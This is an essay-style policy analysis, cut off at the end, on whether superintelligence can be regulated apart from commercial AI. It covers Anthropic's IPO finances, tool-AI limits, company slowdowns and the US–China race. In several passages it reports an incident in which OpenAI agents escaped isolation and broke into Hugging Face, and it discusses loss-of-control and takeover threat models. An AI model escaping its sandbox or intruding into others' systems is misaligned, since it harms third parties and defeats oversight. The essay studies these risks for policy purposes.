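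The incidents of 2026 made present and future harm harder to separate. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company suffered an intrusion that would have been a crime if a person had done it, and the event was also the clearest warning yet about loss of control. A government that wanted only to protect today's businesses would have good reason to demand incident reports, better isolation of test systems and clear liability, and someone worried only about superintelligence would ask for much the same measures.

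The overlap is only partial. Inspecting a training run doesn't help a job applicant rejected by a biased program, or an author whose books a company used without permission. O'Shaughnessy's warning still applies to these problems, although superintelligence has clearly not crowded them out in Washington, where the White House's legislative framework of March 2026 is almost entirely about ordinary commercial AI. A separate authority for superintelligence could even reduce the competition for attention by leaving existing regulators free to deal with jobs, privacy and copyright, provided Congress funded it without taking money and staff from them.

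## Can superintelligence be separated from the companies that sell AI?

Any separate authority would have to regulate companies whose business is selling AI. Anthropic, for example, uses Claude to write its own software and sells Claude to businesses that do the same. The chips that answer customers' questions can also train the next model, many of the same engineers work on both, and sales help pay for both. Skeptics of separate governance conclude that the commercial race and the race to superintelligence are the same, so any rule strict enough to restrain superintelligence would also restrain ordinary business.

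Superintelligence and commercial AI would share models and chips, but that alone doesn't rule out separate rules. The same centrifuges, buildings and staff can enrich uranium to about 3–5% for a power station or to about 90% for a bomb. International inspectors still hold the operator to an enrichment limit, because they can enter the plant and enrichment is easy to measure. Nobody has an equally good measure for AI, so shared models and chips matter mainly because they make it harder to detect when someone breaks the rules.

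Sharing also gives governments a way to put pressure on these companies. If a laboratory breaks rules about research, a regulator can threaten its sales, as the EU can by ordering a model off the market. The regulator would have much less power over a laboratory with nothing to sell.

### How sales pay for stronger models

Anthropic is the easiest company to study because it had to publish its accounts before listing its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026. The 2025 figures below come from Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), and those for the first half of 2026 come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). The third-quarter figures come from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026).

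| Period | Revenue | Spending on computing | Computing per dollar of revenue | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $7.3 billion | $1.59 | More than $8 billion |
| January–June 2026 | $16.3 billion | $8.95 billion | $0.55 | $0.69 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | About $10 billion | About $0.59 | $0.57 billion |

American rules require audited annual accounts in a prospectus, so an auditor should have checked the 2025 figures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the third-quarter figures are unaudited. Half-year figures are usually unaudited too. Anthropic's much larger net losses, such as $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, mostly reflect an accounting rule that counts a rise in the value of its convertible notes as a loss.

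Anthropic's customers are mainly businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work. Anthropic spends more than half of what they pay on computing, both to serve them and to train new models, which then attract more business. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic told investors that releases drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of them to stay competitive, according to Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

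Some evidence suggests that customers follow the strongest model. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026 but grew by only 47% in the third, when the company returned to an operating loss. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz) attributes the slowdown partly to unpopular Claude models and an impressive rival, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI told investors that its growth accelerated after it launched Astra. But one quarter at two companies is weak evidence. *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Understanding AI, 2026) raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is nearing saturation. If so, a stronger model might no longer bring in enough new sales to cover its cost.

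Investors can also pay for stronger models before customers do. In 2025 Anthropic's computing bill was larger than its revenue. The November listing and a private sale of shares then raised $107.3 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026). That is more than three times Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year. The shares valued Anthropic at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). This is about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, which makes sense only if investors expect sales to keep growing fast.

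Amazon and Google, which together own 28.4% of Anthropic, also sell it computing power, resell Claude and make competing models. A government that wanted to move superintelligence research out of commercial companies would also have to separate these overlapping roles. OpenAI similarly depends on Microsoft as a supplier. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites press reports of audited accounts in which close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft.

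Anthropic has also made commitments that depend on growth. They total about $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, almost all for computing. About $70.7 billion falls due within 12 months of September, slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at the third quarter's pace. It must pay several of its largest suppliers "regardless of actual usage", so it would still owe most of this money if it slowed down. It could afford a short delay, though, since it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before the listing.

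These figures support the objection that a limit on capability would hurt AI companies, but they don't show that it would ruin them. If a law stopped every company at the same level of capability, Anthropic could go on selling its current models without losing customers to a better one. Investors who had paid for rapid growth would lose a lot, so they have a strong reason to oppose such a law.

### Models that never go on sale

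Product-safety laws usually take effect when a company puts something on the market. A carmaker must meet safety standards before it sells a car, and must recall the car if the brakes fail. When a company uses an AI model only for its own research, a regulator has no sale to approve or product to recall. The model can still help build its successor, and it can escape, as OpenAI's internal research model did in the Hugging Face incident.

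AI companies now do a great deal of work with their own models. Financial Express reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September. Based on the prospectus, Mowshowitz thinks the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI. Anthropic warns investors that using AI to speed up its research may make its models' capabilities advance faster than its safety work, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). Anthropic could use a model in all these ways without selling it to anyone.

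Customers also cannot tell, even by testing a product thoroughly, how its developer divides research between safety and other work. By its own figures, Anthropic gave safety 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one sample week in July, and 12% of the portion used by AI systems doing that work.

Strict rules that apply only to products could make the problem worse. If a laboratory had to test a model for three months before selling it but could use it internally at once, it would have more reason to keep its best model for its own research. The need for revenue would discourage this, because the laboratory earns nothing from a model it doesn't sell. But revenue would matter less if the laboratory decided that faster research was worth more than sales, as one racing to build superintelligence most likely would.

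Ordinary liability law fills part of the gap, since Hugging Face could in principle sue over the break-in whether or not the model was a product. But courts act after the harm, and the case for separate rules depends on irreparable harms. Rules that prevent such harms have to cover training and internal use, as Amodei's proposals do, and inspectors need access to systems that customers never see.

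### Aguirre's case for tools

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark and others, makes the strongest case that the technology itself can be separated. He asks what kind of system a company is building, whatever the company's reasons. In the *Executive summary* of *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he describes AGI by three properties:

- autonomy, meaning how independently a system acts;
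- generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks it can handle and adapt to;
- intelligence, meaning how good it is at cognitive tasks.

Aguirre would forbid systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the level of the most capable people. A system that lacks one of the three still needs people. An adviser that can't act needs somebody to carry out its advice, a Go program can't run a company, and an independent assistant of modest ability needs help when a task gets difficult. A system with all three could replace people entirely. Aguirre thinks people could not control such a system once it surpassed them, because they could neither understand nor predict it. He therefore expects AGI to take power away from whoever builds it, rather than let the first developer dominate everyone else.

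He worries least about systems with only one of the properties. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same essay, gives examples including a program that bids in auctions, a small language model and AlphaGo, which plays Go. Systems with two are more useful but riskier, such as an expert adviser that answers questions on any subject but takes no action. Developers could also combine several systems under human supervision, as long as none of those systems was close to AGI.

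Aguirre sets two conditions for calling a powerful system a tool. People must make the important decisions, and if the system acts alone, its maker must guarantee limits on what it can do. He defines a guarantee as a probability of failure together with a reason to believe it. For instance, engineers might prove mathematically that a person can always shut a program down. They can already prove simple properties of short programs. Aguirre hopes that AI will help extend such proofs to much larger programs and perhaps to AI itself, but he calls this very ambitious.

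To enforce the line, he proposes hard limits on the computing power used to train models and on the computing power used to run them, which the European and Californian thresholds do not cover. He would also make developers strictly liable for systems that combine the three properties, so they would have to pay for any harm even if they had been careful. More limited systems would have some protection from this liability, which would give companies a financial reason to build them.

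Aguirre's ban would leave a large industry open. Companies could sell specialised models, research tools for biologists and chemists, superhuman systems for narrow jobs such as recognising speech, and general systems at human level but not above it. They would still need enormous numbers of chips. Aguirre expects them to spend less on making models bigger and more on making small ones better. But he thinks companies are racing to AGI because they hope to automate human labour and capture a significant part of the world's $100 trillion annual output. His ban would therefore allow much of what AI companies sell now but rule out the most valuable product they hope to sell.

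Aguirre admits that waiting would delay some cures, but he replies that people could still build AGI once somebody knew how to make it safe, and that almost everyone would then benefit. People who died during the wait would not benefit, and about 60 million people die every year. But a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, as many as occur in about 13 years. Someone who accepts that estimate should prefer to wait several years if doing so would remove the risk, even if AGI would have prevented every death in the meantime.

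### What customers want to buy

Aguirre's distinction is hardest to maintain where customers want all three properties at once. Much of Anthropic's growth has come from Claude Code, which can read a company's files, change its programs, test the changes and correct its own mistakes. According to Financial Express, the number of customers spending $100,000 or more a year with Anthropic grew about twelvefold in a year, to over 11,900. Not all of them are buying agents, but autonomy is a large part of a coding assistant's value.

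Suppose an agent needs a person's approval every ten minutes, and each approval takes a minute. One person can supervise at most ten agents. If each agent needs approval only once an hour, the same person can supervise 60. Every check a developer removes saves its customers wages, so a company that keeps people closely involved will lose some business to a competitor that doesn't.

When Aguirre published his essay in 2025, autonomy lagged behind the other two properties, and he could still say that most AI systems left the important decisions to people. Since then, models such as Claude Mythos Preview have begun to complete tasks that take people many hours, so the products he expected to stay well inside his line are moving towards it.

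Companies could still sell agents that work alone within fixed limits. A coding agent might be allowed to change one program but not to access the internet, and a person might have to approve its work before customers used it. Many businesses would accept this because they don't want an agent deleting their files. Aguirre's stricter condition is a much bigger obstacle, because no one can yet give a trustworthy probability that a large neural network will stay within its limits. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated when they reached Hugging Face.

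Customers can also add autonomy after buying a model. Within weeks of GPT-4's release in March 2023, a developer published AutoGPT, a program that let the model set its own tasks and use the results in its next step. It worked poorly, mainly because GPT-4 kept getting stuck, but the same method works better with a more capable model. A regulator who approved a model as a passive adviser would still need rules about what customers may connect it to.

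Tool AI is therefore easier to define than superintelligence, but the definition draws a line through one of the fastest-growing parts of laboratories' business, not between their business and their research. Strict liability might work better than a ban for agents close to that line, because sellers would have to charge more for full autonomy and customers who didn't need it would choose a cheaper tool. Liability would not work for the worst disasters, which no company could pay for.

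### Slowing down alone

A company can also separate the two races itself by continuing to sell its products while slowing its research, as both leading laboratories did in late 2026.

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. It lost research time and says that the pause hurt its competitive position, but it kept its existing business. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) cites Reuters' sources, who said that in October OpenAI was telling investors its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would rise to $70 billion by the end of the year. The pause may have delayed GPT-6.2 Astra, but OpenAI kept its place at the frontier, and by early December Astra was the newest frontier model.

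Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, said the company wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment work (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

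Losing six weeks is a real sacrifice in a field where the median leader has stayed ahead for about seven weeks. If capability doubles every four months, a laboratory that falls six weeks behind its own schedule has models about 1.3 times less capable than it would have had by the same date. But Anthropic kept selling Claude, which brings in almost $8 billion every six weeks at the third quarter's pace. It could also use the time to refine existing models or do other research. It had released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, less than two weeks after Amodei called for the industry to slow down.

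Outsiders can see when a company releases a model and what it charges, but not whether its chips are training a new one. Only people inside Anthropic know when it originally planned to start training. A less honest company could describe an ordinary technical delay as restraint, or pause one training run and use the chips for another.

Anthropic's claim is easier to trust because the company now has public shareholders, who could sue if it lied about something important to its business, and because outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI has promised to bring in evaluators too. But Mowshowitz says that neither company gives evaluators as much access as employees, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. To confirm a delay, an evaluator would need to see the training schedules from before and after the change, and the public would need to see the evaluator's findings without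 heavy redaction.

Anthropic's leaders also have more freedom to slow down than most executives. The seven founders control a share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, so outside shareholders can't remove them for delaying a model. Yet Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but wants any broader slowdown to apply to the whole industry. The six-week delay, which Amodei announced 11 days after the shares began trading, goes a little further than that, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would accept a six-month delay while its rivals continued.

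### The race to the top

Amodei thinks one company's restraint could spread through a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic publishes its safety methods for others to adopt, and its careful practices attract good staff and put pressure on rivals to match them. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

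He insists that this doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. But he admits that while Anthropic has more influence over other companies when it leads, its efforts to lead also speed up the whole field. He thinks the strategy still works when Anthropic is behind, though less powerfully, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

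Mowshowitz accepts that the recruiting tactic can work, but he worries that candidates may praise whatever they think Anthropic wants praised and so mislead its rivals about what matters. His main objection is that Anthropic races towards superintelligence in order to lead on safety, which encourages others to race towards both. He considers even Anthropic's standard of safety badly inadequate, so he thinks the world gets too little in return for the extra speed. If the strategy also works from second place, as Amodei says, Anthropic has less excuse for trying to come first.

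The evaluators are a good test because both sides can cite them as evidence. Anthropic committed itself to the idea first and OpenAI followed, as Amodei's theory predicts. But both then restricted the evaluators' access when it threatened their trade secrets. Companies seem willing to copy a safety practice when it is visible and requires fairly little sacrifice, and much less willing when doing so would mean losing a lead. If a rival copied the six-week delay, that would be much stronger evidence for Amodei's theory.

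Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei gives no reason to think the company would notice in time. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also claims in its prospectus that it will lose to rivals if it fails to "close the loop". If that means full recursive self-improvement, the business plan contradicts Amodei's view that this would be dangerous and ill-advised. If it means only that AI helps human researchers, the plan is compatible with his view, but Anthropic would have a strong commercial reason to keep reducing their role.

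### Who gains from each story?

Companies have profited from describing AI as a race with China. Transformer's investigation, which draws largely on a then-forthcoming paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell, dates American fears of losing an AI race to China to 2017. According to The New Yorker, Altman warned American intelligence officials that year of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to compete. A year later Zuckerberg told senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website urging Californians to oppose SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, on the grounds that it would "let China take the lead on AI". The bill did not become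 law. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, including to support weaker copyright limits on training data.

Companies have also used the race to support opposite policies. Anthropic cites the danger of China building powerful AI first as a reason to restrict chip exports. Nvidia opposes those restrictions and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each company's position suits its business, since Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories that want the chips, and Nvidia wants to sell to them.

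Some of the same people now ask for restraint. Greg Brockman, who signed OpenAI's November essay on keeping people in control, had helped launch the political fund Leading the Future in August 2025. The fund raised over $100 million to support candidates with a "pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that it said would help China gain superiority. Brockman may have changed his mind, or he may think common standards for superintelligence are compatible with light rules for everything else. Legislators will have to see which position he funds.

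Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funded some of the groups that promoted export controls and once gave OpenAI $30 million. Transformer discloses these connections, and they don't make the article's quotations or lobbying records less accurate. The article's judgments about which motives mattered most warrant more caution because they are harder to check.

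Other critics accuse companies of exaggerating the danger of superintelligence to obtain rules that protect them. According to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), some people in Silicon Valley see Amodei as a "doomer" who wants to slow AI down and shut out the competition. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's latest proposals have met "a chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

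Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Rules can also protect a large company simply by being expensive to follow. If compliance cost every frontier developer $50 million a year, Anthropic would pay less than 0.1% of its annualized third-quarter revenue, while a challenger with revenue of $500 million would pay 10%. A limit on capability, by contrast, hurts the leader, because rivals can catch up while it waits. But such a limit might still help the established companies as a group by sparing them the cost of training ever larger models.

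A company's motive doesn't show whether its claim is true. DuPont, once the world's largest maker of CFCs, opposed limits on these gases for years. In 1986 it began to support an international limit, and it expected to sell the substitutes. It had a financial motive in both periods, but the gases were damaging the ozone layer throughout, as scientists established by measuring the atmosphere. Anthropic might similarly benefit from strict rules on superintelligence and still be right about the danger. Investors who oppose such rules also have money at stake.

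A company's motives matter more when outsiders can't check its claims. Amodei stresses the danger of AI when he addresses legislators, but Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic played it down in the prospectus, although the draft did mention "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list every conceivable risk in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so even that warning is weaker evidence than it looks. Legislators should give more weight to claims that outsiders can test, such as whether an agent stays within its limits. They should also let someone other than the leading laboratories decide at what point the rules apply.

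## Could separate rules work if a rival state refused them?

An American law can stop OpenAI from training a model, but it can't stop DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou. In ordinary markets a country can tolerate this. If strict safety rules make its cars more expensive, foreign carmakers sell more cars for a while, and the government can change the rules. But if the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, a government that restrains only its own laboratories may end up at the mercy of a rival that didn't restrain its own. The objection that a rival could refuse the rules is therefore strongest against people who think the race to superintelligence is different from ordinary commercial competition.

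### How far can the leader slow down?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for restraint but accepts part of this objection. His September plan includes outside evaluators, common limits for companies in democracies, and an attempt by democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He warns that some of these steps may be much harder than others.

China limits how much the democracies can do alone. Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?* that Amodei thinks American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, or those projects could pull ahead. Amodei expects the Chinese projects to take risks that American companies try to prevent. If those projects avoided disaster, he expects they would be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones.

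On this view, a country six months ahead can spend up to six months on safety. The year or two that Amodei hopes to gain is longer than most recent estimates of the American lead, so his plan requires a longer lead as well as slower progress. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, Amodei urged democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" by refusing to sell China advanced chips and by stopping unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one.

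Trump also wants a large lead over China but doesn't want to use it to slow down. He called efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States (WYSO, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had already said that America's greatest risk in AI was China getting ahead (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026).

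However, many safety rules would shorten America's lead very little. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a November 2025 essay on Scott Alexander's blog, estimates that America has ten times China's computing power and that this gives it a lead of one to two years. If a safety rule used up 5% of American laboratories' computing power, the advantage would fall from 10 times to 9.5 times. If the lead in time grows with the logarithm of that ratio, the rule would shorten it by about 2%, or between 8 and 16 days. This is a good answer to the claim that tests, audits and incident reports would lose the race, but it does not help defend the one-sided pause in the Sanders–Casar bill.

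Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is large enough to make the China objection fairly weak. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined, which would show how much of Amodei's opposition depends on China. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. But he also values AI's benefits and thinks people can build it safely, and those reasons would remain even if China signed.

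### From a better model to domination

Bauschard, who writes a newsletter about AI and education, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. He also wants democracies to have good cyber defences and drones. But he argues that Amodei asserts rather than shows that a lead in AI would let China dominate other countries.

One country can have the best model while another has better robots, stronger cyber defences or more factories that use AI. A better model might help design a drone, but a country also needs minerals, components, energy, engineers and trained military units before it has a fleet. Bauschard would therefore ask whether a Chinese lead works outside a benchmark, whether it can defeat American countermeasures, whether China can deploy it at scale, and whether it will survive the next American release.

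He describes one alarming possibility, a Chinese system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure while American systems could neither detect the attack nor recover from it. That gap would be dangerous regardless of how the two countries ranked on a leaderboard.

These questions don't rule out domination. Cyberattacks need few factories, and if AI research accelerates sharply, a small lead could become a large one before anyone has answered the questions. But Bauschard is right that Amodei has the burden of proof, because "China might get ahead" could otherwise justify almost any risk. A government that took Bauschard's questions seriously would look for specific weaknesses and fix them, which it could do under strict limits on superintelligence.

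Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI could escape human control and then treating it as an obedient weapon whenever he discusses China. This is somewhat unfair, since Amodei mentions the risk that Chinese projects will fail to align their systems. The criticism applies better to the American side of the argument, because a lead does little to protect the United States if it can't control the AI it builds.

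In *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* (May 2026), Anthropic argues that leading countries can shape the rules and norms for AI, and that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it. Jeffrey Ding compares the company's views to religious dogma in his newsletter ChinAI (*Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*). The lead in computing power is well documented, so his criticism applies better to Anthropic's inference that the lead can bring lasting political influence.

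### Why racing might defeat its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that racing to build superintelligence would be a mistake even under the assumptions of people who favor it. They distinguish this race from the pursuit of a general technological advantage, which they describe as the dominant aim in American politics at the time. A country pursues a general advantage by having better chips, industries and weapons than its rivals, who can respond by improving their own. No single invention decides the competition. A government could pursue this kind of advantage while refusing to build superintelligence.

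A race to superintelligence makes sense only under stronger assumptions. The first state to build superintelligence would have to gain a decisive military advantage, which means a sudden leap in power that defeats even nuclear deterrence. States would also have to understand this and care above all about their survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that if these assumptions are true, a racing state would have to overcome three dangers.

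A nuclear-armed rival that expected the leader's superintelligence to defeat its deterrent would have good reason to attack before the leader finished building it. The rival might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories, hoping to keep the war limited. Better security could make an attack more likely, because a rival that can't steal the research has more reason to attack. But if the rival can steal it, the leader gains no lasting advantage. The rival might not attack if it didn't understand what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing. It might not know about the project, but enormous data centres are hard to hide. It might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time for safety.

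**Loss of control.** To give its owner a decisive advantage, a superintelligence would have to be stronger than every other country's AI and armed forces. This probably requires capability to rise extremely fast, so methods for controlling weaker systems might stop working before developers had found replacements. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race makes loss of control more likely, and that losing control of something stronger than any army would be catastrophic. They don't estimate how likely loss of control is.

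The few people in charge of a system that could defeat every foreign army could also use it to overcome opponents at home. The United States might therefore lose its liberal democracy even after winning a race meant to protect it.

This argument works against someone who thinks the first superintelligence will give its builder a decisive advantage and that America must therefore build it. It is much weaker against officials who expect a large but not decisive advantage, because they can want to stay ahead without believing that China would start a war over it. If Fearon is right that even AGI couldn't safely disarm a nuclear power, there is less danger of a preventive war, but also less reason to race.

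### How much trust would an agreement need?

Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too, and not a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is always the better choice. They illustrate this with the payoffs below. The paper doesn't label the numbers in each pair, but the cells where only one side races match its description only if the first number is for China, which chooses the column.

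| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | China 10, US 10 | China 2, US 0 |
| **US races** | China 0, US 2 | China 1, US 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 10 by holding back and 2 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. When both hold back or both race, neither side gains by changing its choice alone, so either outcome can last.

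The best choice depends on what each side believes about the other. Let *p* be the probability, in Washington's view, that China will hold back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* to the United States, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better if

10*p* > 1 + *p*,

which means that *p* must be above 1/9, or about 11%. Cooperation fails if either government thinks the other is less likely than that to cooperate. This is why Katzke and Futerman say that verification could be far from perfect and still work.

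The low figure depends mainly on how bad it is to win the race alone. The table below varies only that payoff.

| Value of racing while the other side holds back | Probability of cooperation needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 6 | 20% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 9.9 | 91% |
| 10 or more | No probability is high enough |

At any value above 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Two governments could therefore agree that a mutual race would be terrible and still fail to cooperate because one thought it could win safely.

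Another example in the paper requires much more trust. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers just as bad, so it goes ahead. A verification system would change its decision by cutting the chance of a Chinese project to below 10%.

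The example leaves out war and concentrated power. Suppose the United States had an 80% chance of avoiding war, a 90% chance of controlling its system and a 70% chance of remaining a democracy afterwards. Its chance of avoiding all three dangers would be about 50%. If any one of these failures were as bad as a Chinese superintelligence, the United States should hold back unless it thought China was more likely than not to build one. These probabilities are invented, but they show why the paper's argument depends on all three dangers.

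Governments may not weigh every danger of a race to superintelligence. The officials who decide whether to race could themselves gain power at home, so the danger of concentrated power might not deter them. Katzke and Futerman treat a country as a single rational actor, which hides this conflict between the officials' interests and the country's. They also expect little need for enforcement because a race would be so dangerous for both sides, but that holds only while neither side believes it has found a safe way to win.

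### Threatening sabotage

A government could also try to restrain a rival that refuses to sign any agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI treat the threat of attack as stabilizing.

They call their idea "mutual assured AI malfunction". A state that tries to dominate others through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals could begin with spying, move on to covert interference with training runs and, if that failed, attack data centres openly with cyberweapons or missiles. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from trying. The authors think the leading AI powers are already in this situation. They want countries to go on competing economically while cooperating to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

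The plan's main advantage over an agreement is that it needs no treaty. But critics, including Karl Mueller and two colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, question the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A large nuclear attack is obvious, and a country can retaliate afterwards. Sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, when nobody can be sure how close the rival is. Even METR, which studied Anthropic with the company's permission, could publish only part of what it found. A foreign spy agency would probably have to rely on worse evidence.

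Sabotage might also achieve too little. Destroying a data centre doesn't destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere or the knowledge of the people who built it. A small attack may delay the project by only a few weeks, and a large one may start a war. Because the same data centres also serve commercial customers, an attack could shut down hospitals and banks, and a rival might mistake ordinary commercial expansion for an attempt at dominance.

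### Keeping options open

In September 2026 RAND published "Freedom of Action", a strategy for a government that doesn't know which approach it will need (summarised in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 473*). RAND describes seven possible strategies, ranging from American dominance to a verified global moratorium and, as a last resort, protected settlements where some people might survive. Its "Deterrence" strategy is stricter than the plan by Hendrycks and his co-authors, because the United States would halt its own frontier development above set thresholds while preventing foreign programmes or, if necessary, destroying them.

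The best choice depends on five things that nobody yet knows.

| If it turns out that | The case grows stronger for |
|---|---|
| AI will become dangerous soon | Buying time and building defences |
| People can coexist with advanced AI | Building and using it |
| Countries can cooperate on restraint | Agreements with rivals |
| One country can gain a decisive advantage and keep it | Acting alone |
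| Controls on technology can suppress other countries' programmes | Deterrence |

RAND therefore recommends spending money now to keep more of these strategies possible. The government would develop ways to verify agreements, learn where the world's AI computing power is, train people to regulate AI and plan for emergencies.

This advice about what to build is sensible, and most of it would be useful whether or not China cooperated. It is less helpful on how fast laboratories should go in the meantime. If superintelligence is two years away and a system for verifying an agreement takes three years to build, a government that tries to keep its options open without slowing down will lose the option of an agreement. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks the United States' current approach resembles RAND's "Acceleration" strategy, which relies on markets to produce safety. He compares it to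 spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes.

### Is China running the same race?

The objection assumes that if America slowed down, China would take the lead and use it to build superintelligence. China's official plans give this only limited support. In its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, aimed for adoption of smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These targets are about how widely AI is used rather than about building the most advanced AI.

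Some Chinese companies have larger ambitions, so it would be wrong to claim that nobody in China is racing. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company was aiming for AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only a starting point and said the ultimate goal was a superintelligence that could improve itself.

Their spending is smaller than their ambitions. Alibaba had announced 380 billion yuan, or about $53 billion, for computing and AI over three years. That is less than $18 billion a year from one of China's largest technology companies. The Cipher Brief puts the American industry's spending at more than $500 billion a year. Much of Alibaba's money also goes into a cloud business with ordinary customers.

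*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes Chinese policy as "fast follow". China would accept weaker models for about ten years while it caught up in chipmaking, but put them into factories, robots and weapons faster than America. The essay infers that Chinese leaders don't really believe in superintelligence, because otherwise they would worry much more about being a year or two behind. This inference is weak, because a government that can't get enough chips has to follow, whatever it believes.

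In *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, Rapley (2026) also thinks the two countries are in different contests. He reports that Beijing worries about job losses, cyberattacks and threats to political stability, and has a formal system for regulating AI at home. But he doesn't expect it to slow down to keep an American laboratory from losing control of its system. A Chinese official could support strict rules for AI and refuse a pause without contradiction.

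Belief in a single decisive race is easier to document in Washington. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, many American policymakers and think tanks treat the competition as zero-sum and assume that whoever reaches something like AGI wins. That belief could spread, and Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it thought American companies were close to AGI.

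The evidence suggests that the Chinese state mainly wants AI to be widely adopted, that some Chinese companies also want superintelligence, and that a shortage of chips holds them back. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because China could change its plans faster than it could build chip factories.

The effect of a pause also depends on how the follower keeps up. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation. If China depends heavily on American models, an American pause would slow China too. Suppose China is six months behind and America pauses for a year. Chinese laboratories could catch up in six months by copying, but would then have to make new advances themselves,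 with perhaps a tenth of America's computing power. They would probably lead by less than six months when the pause ended.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

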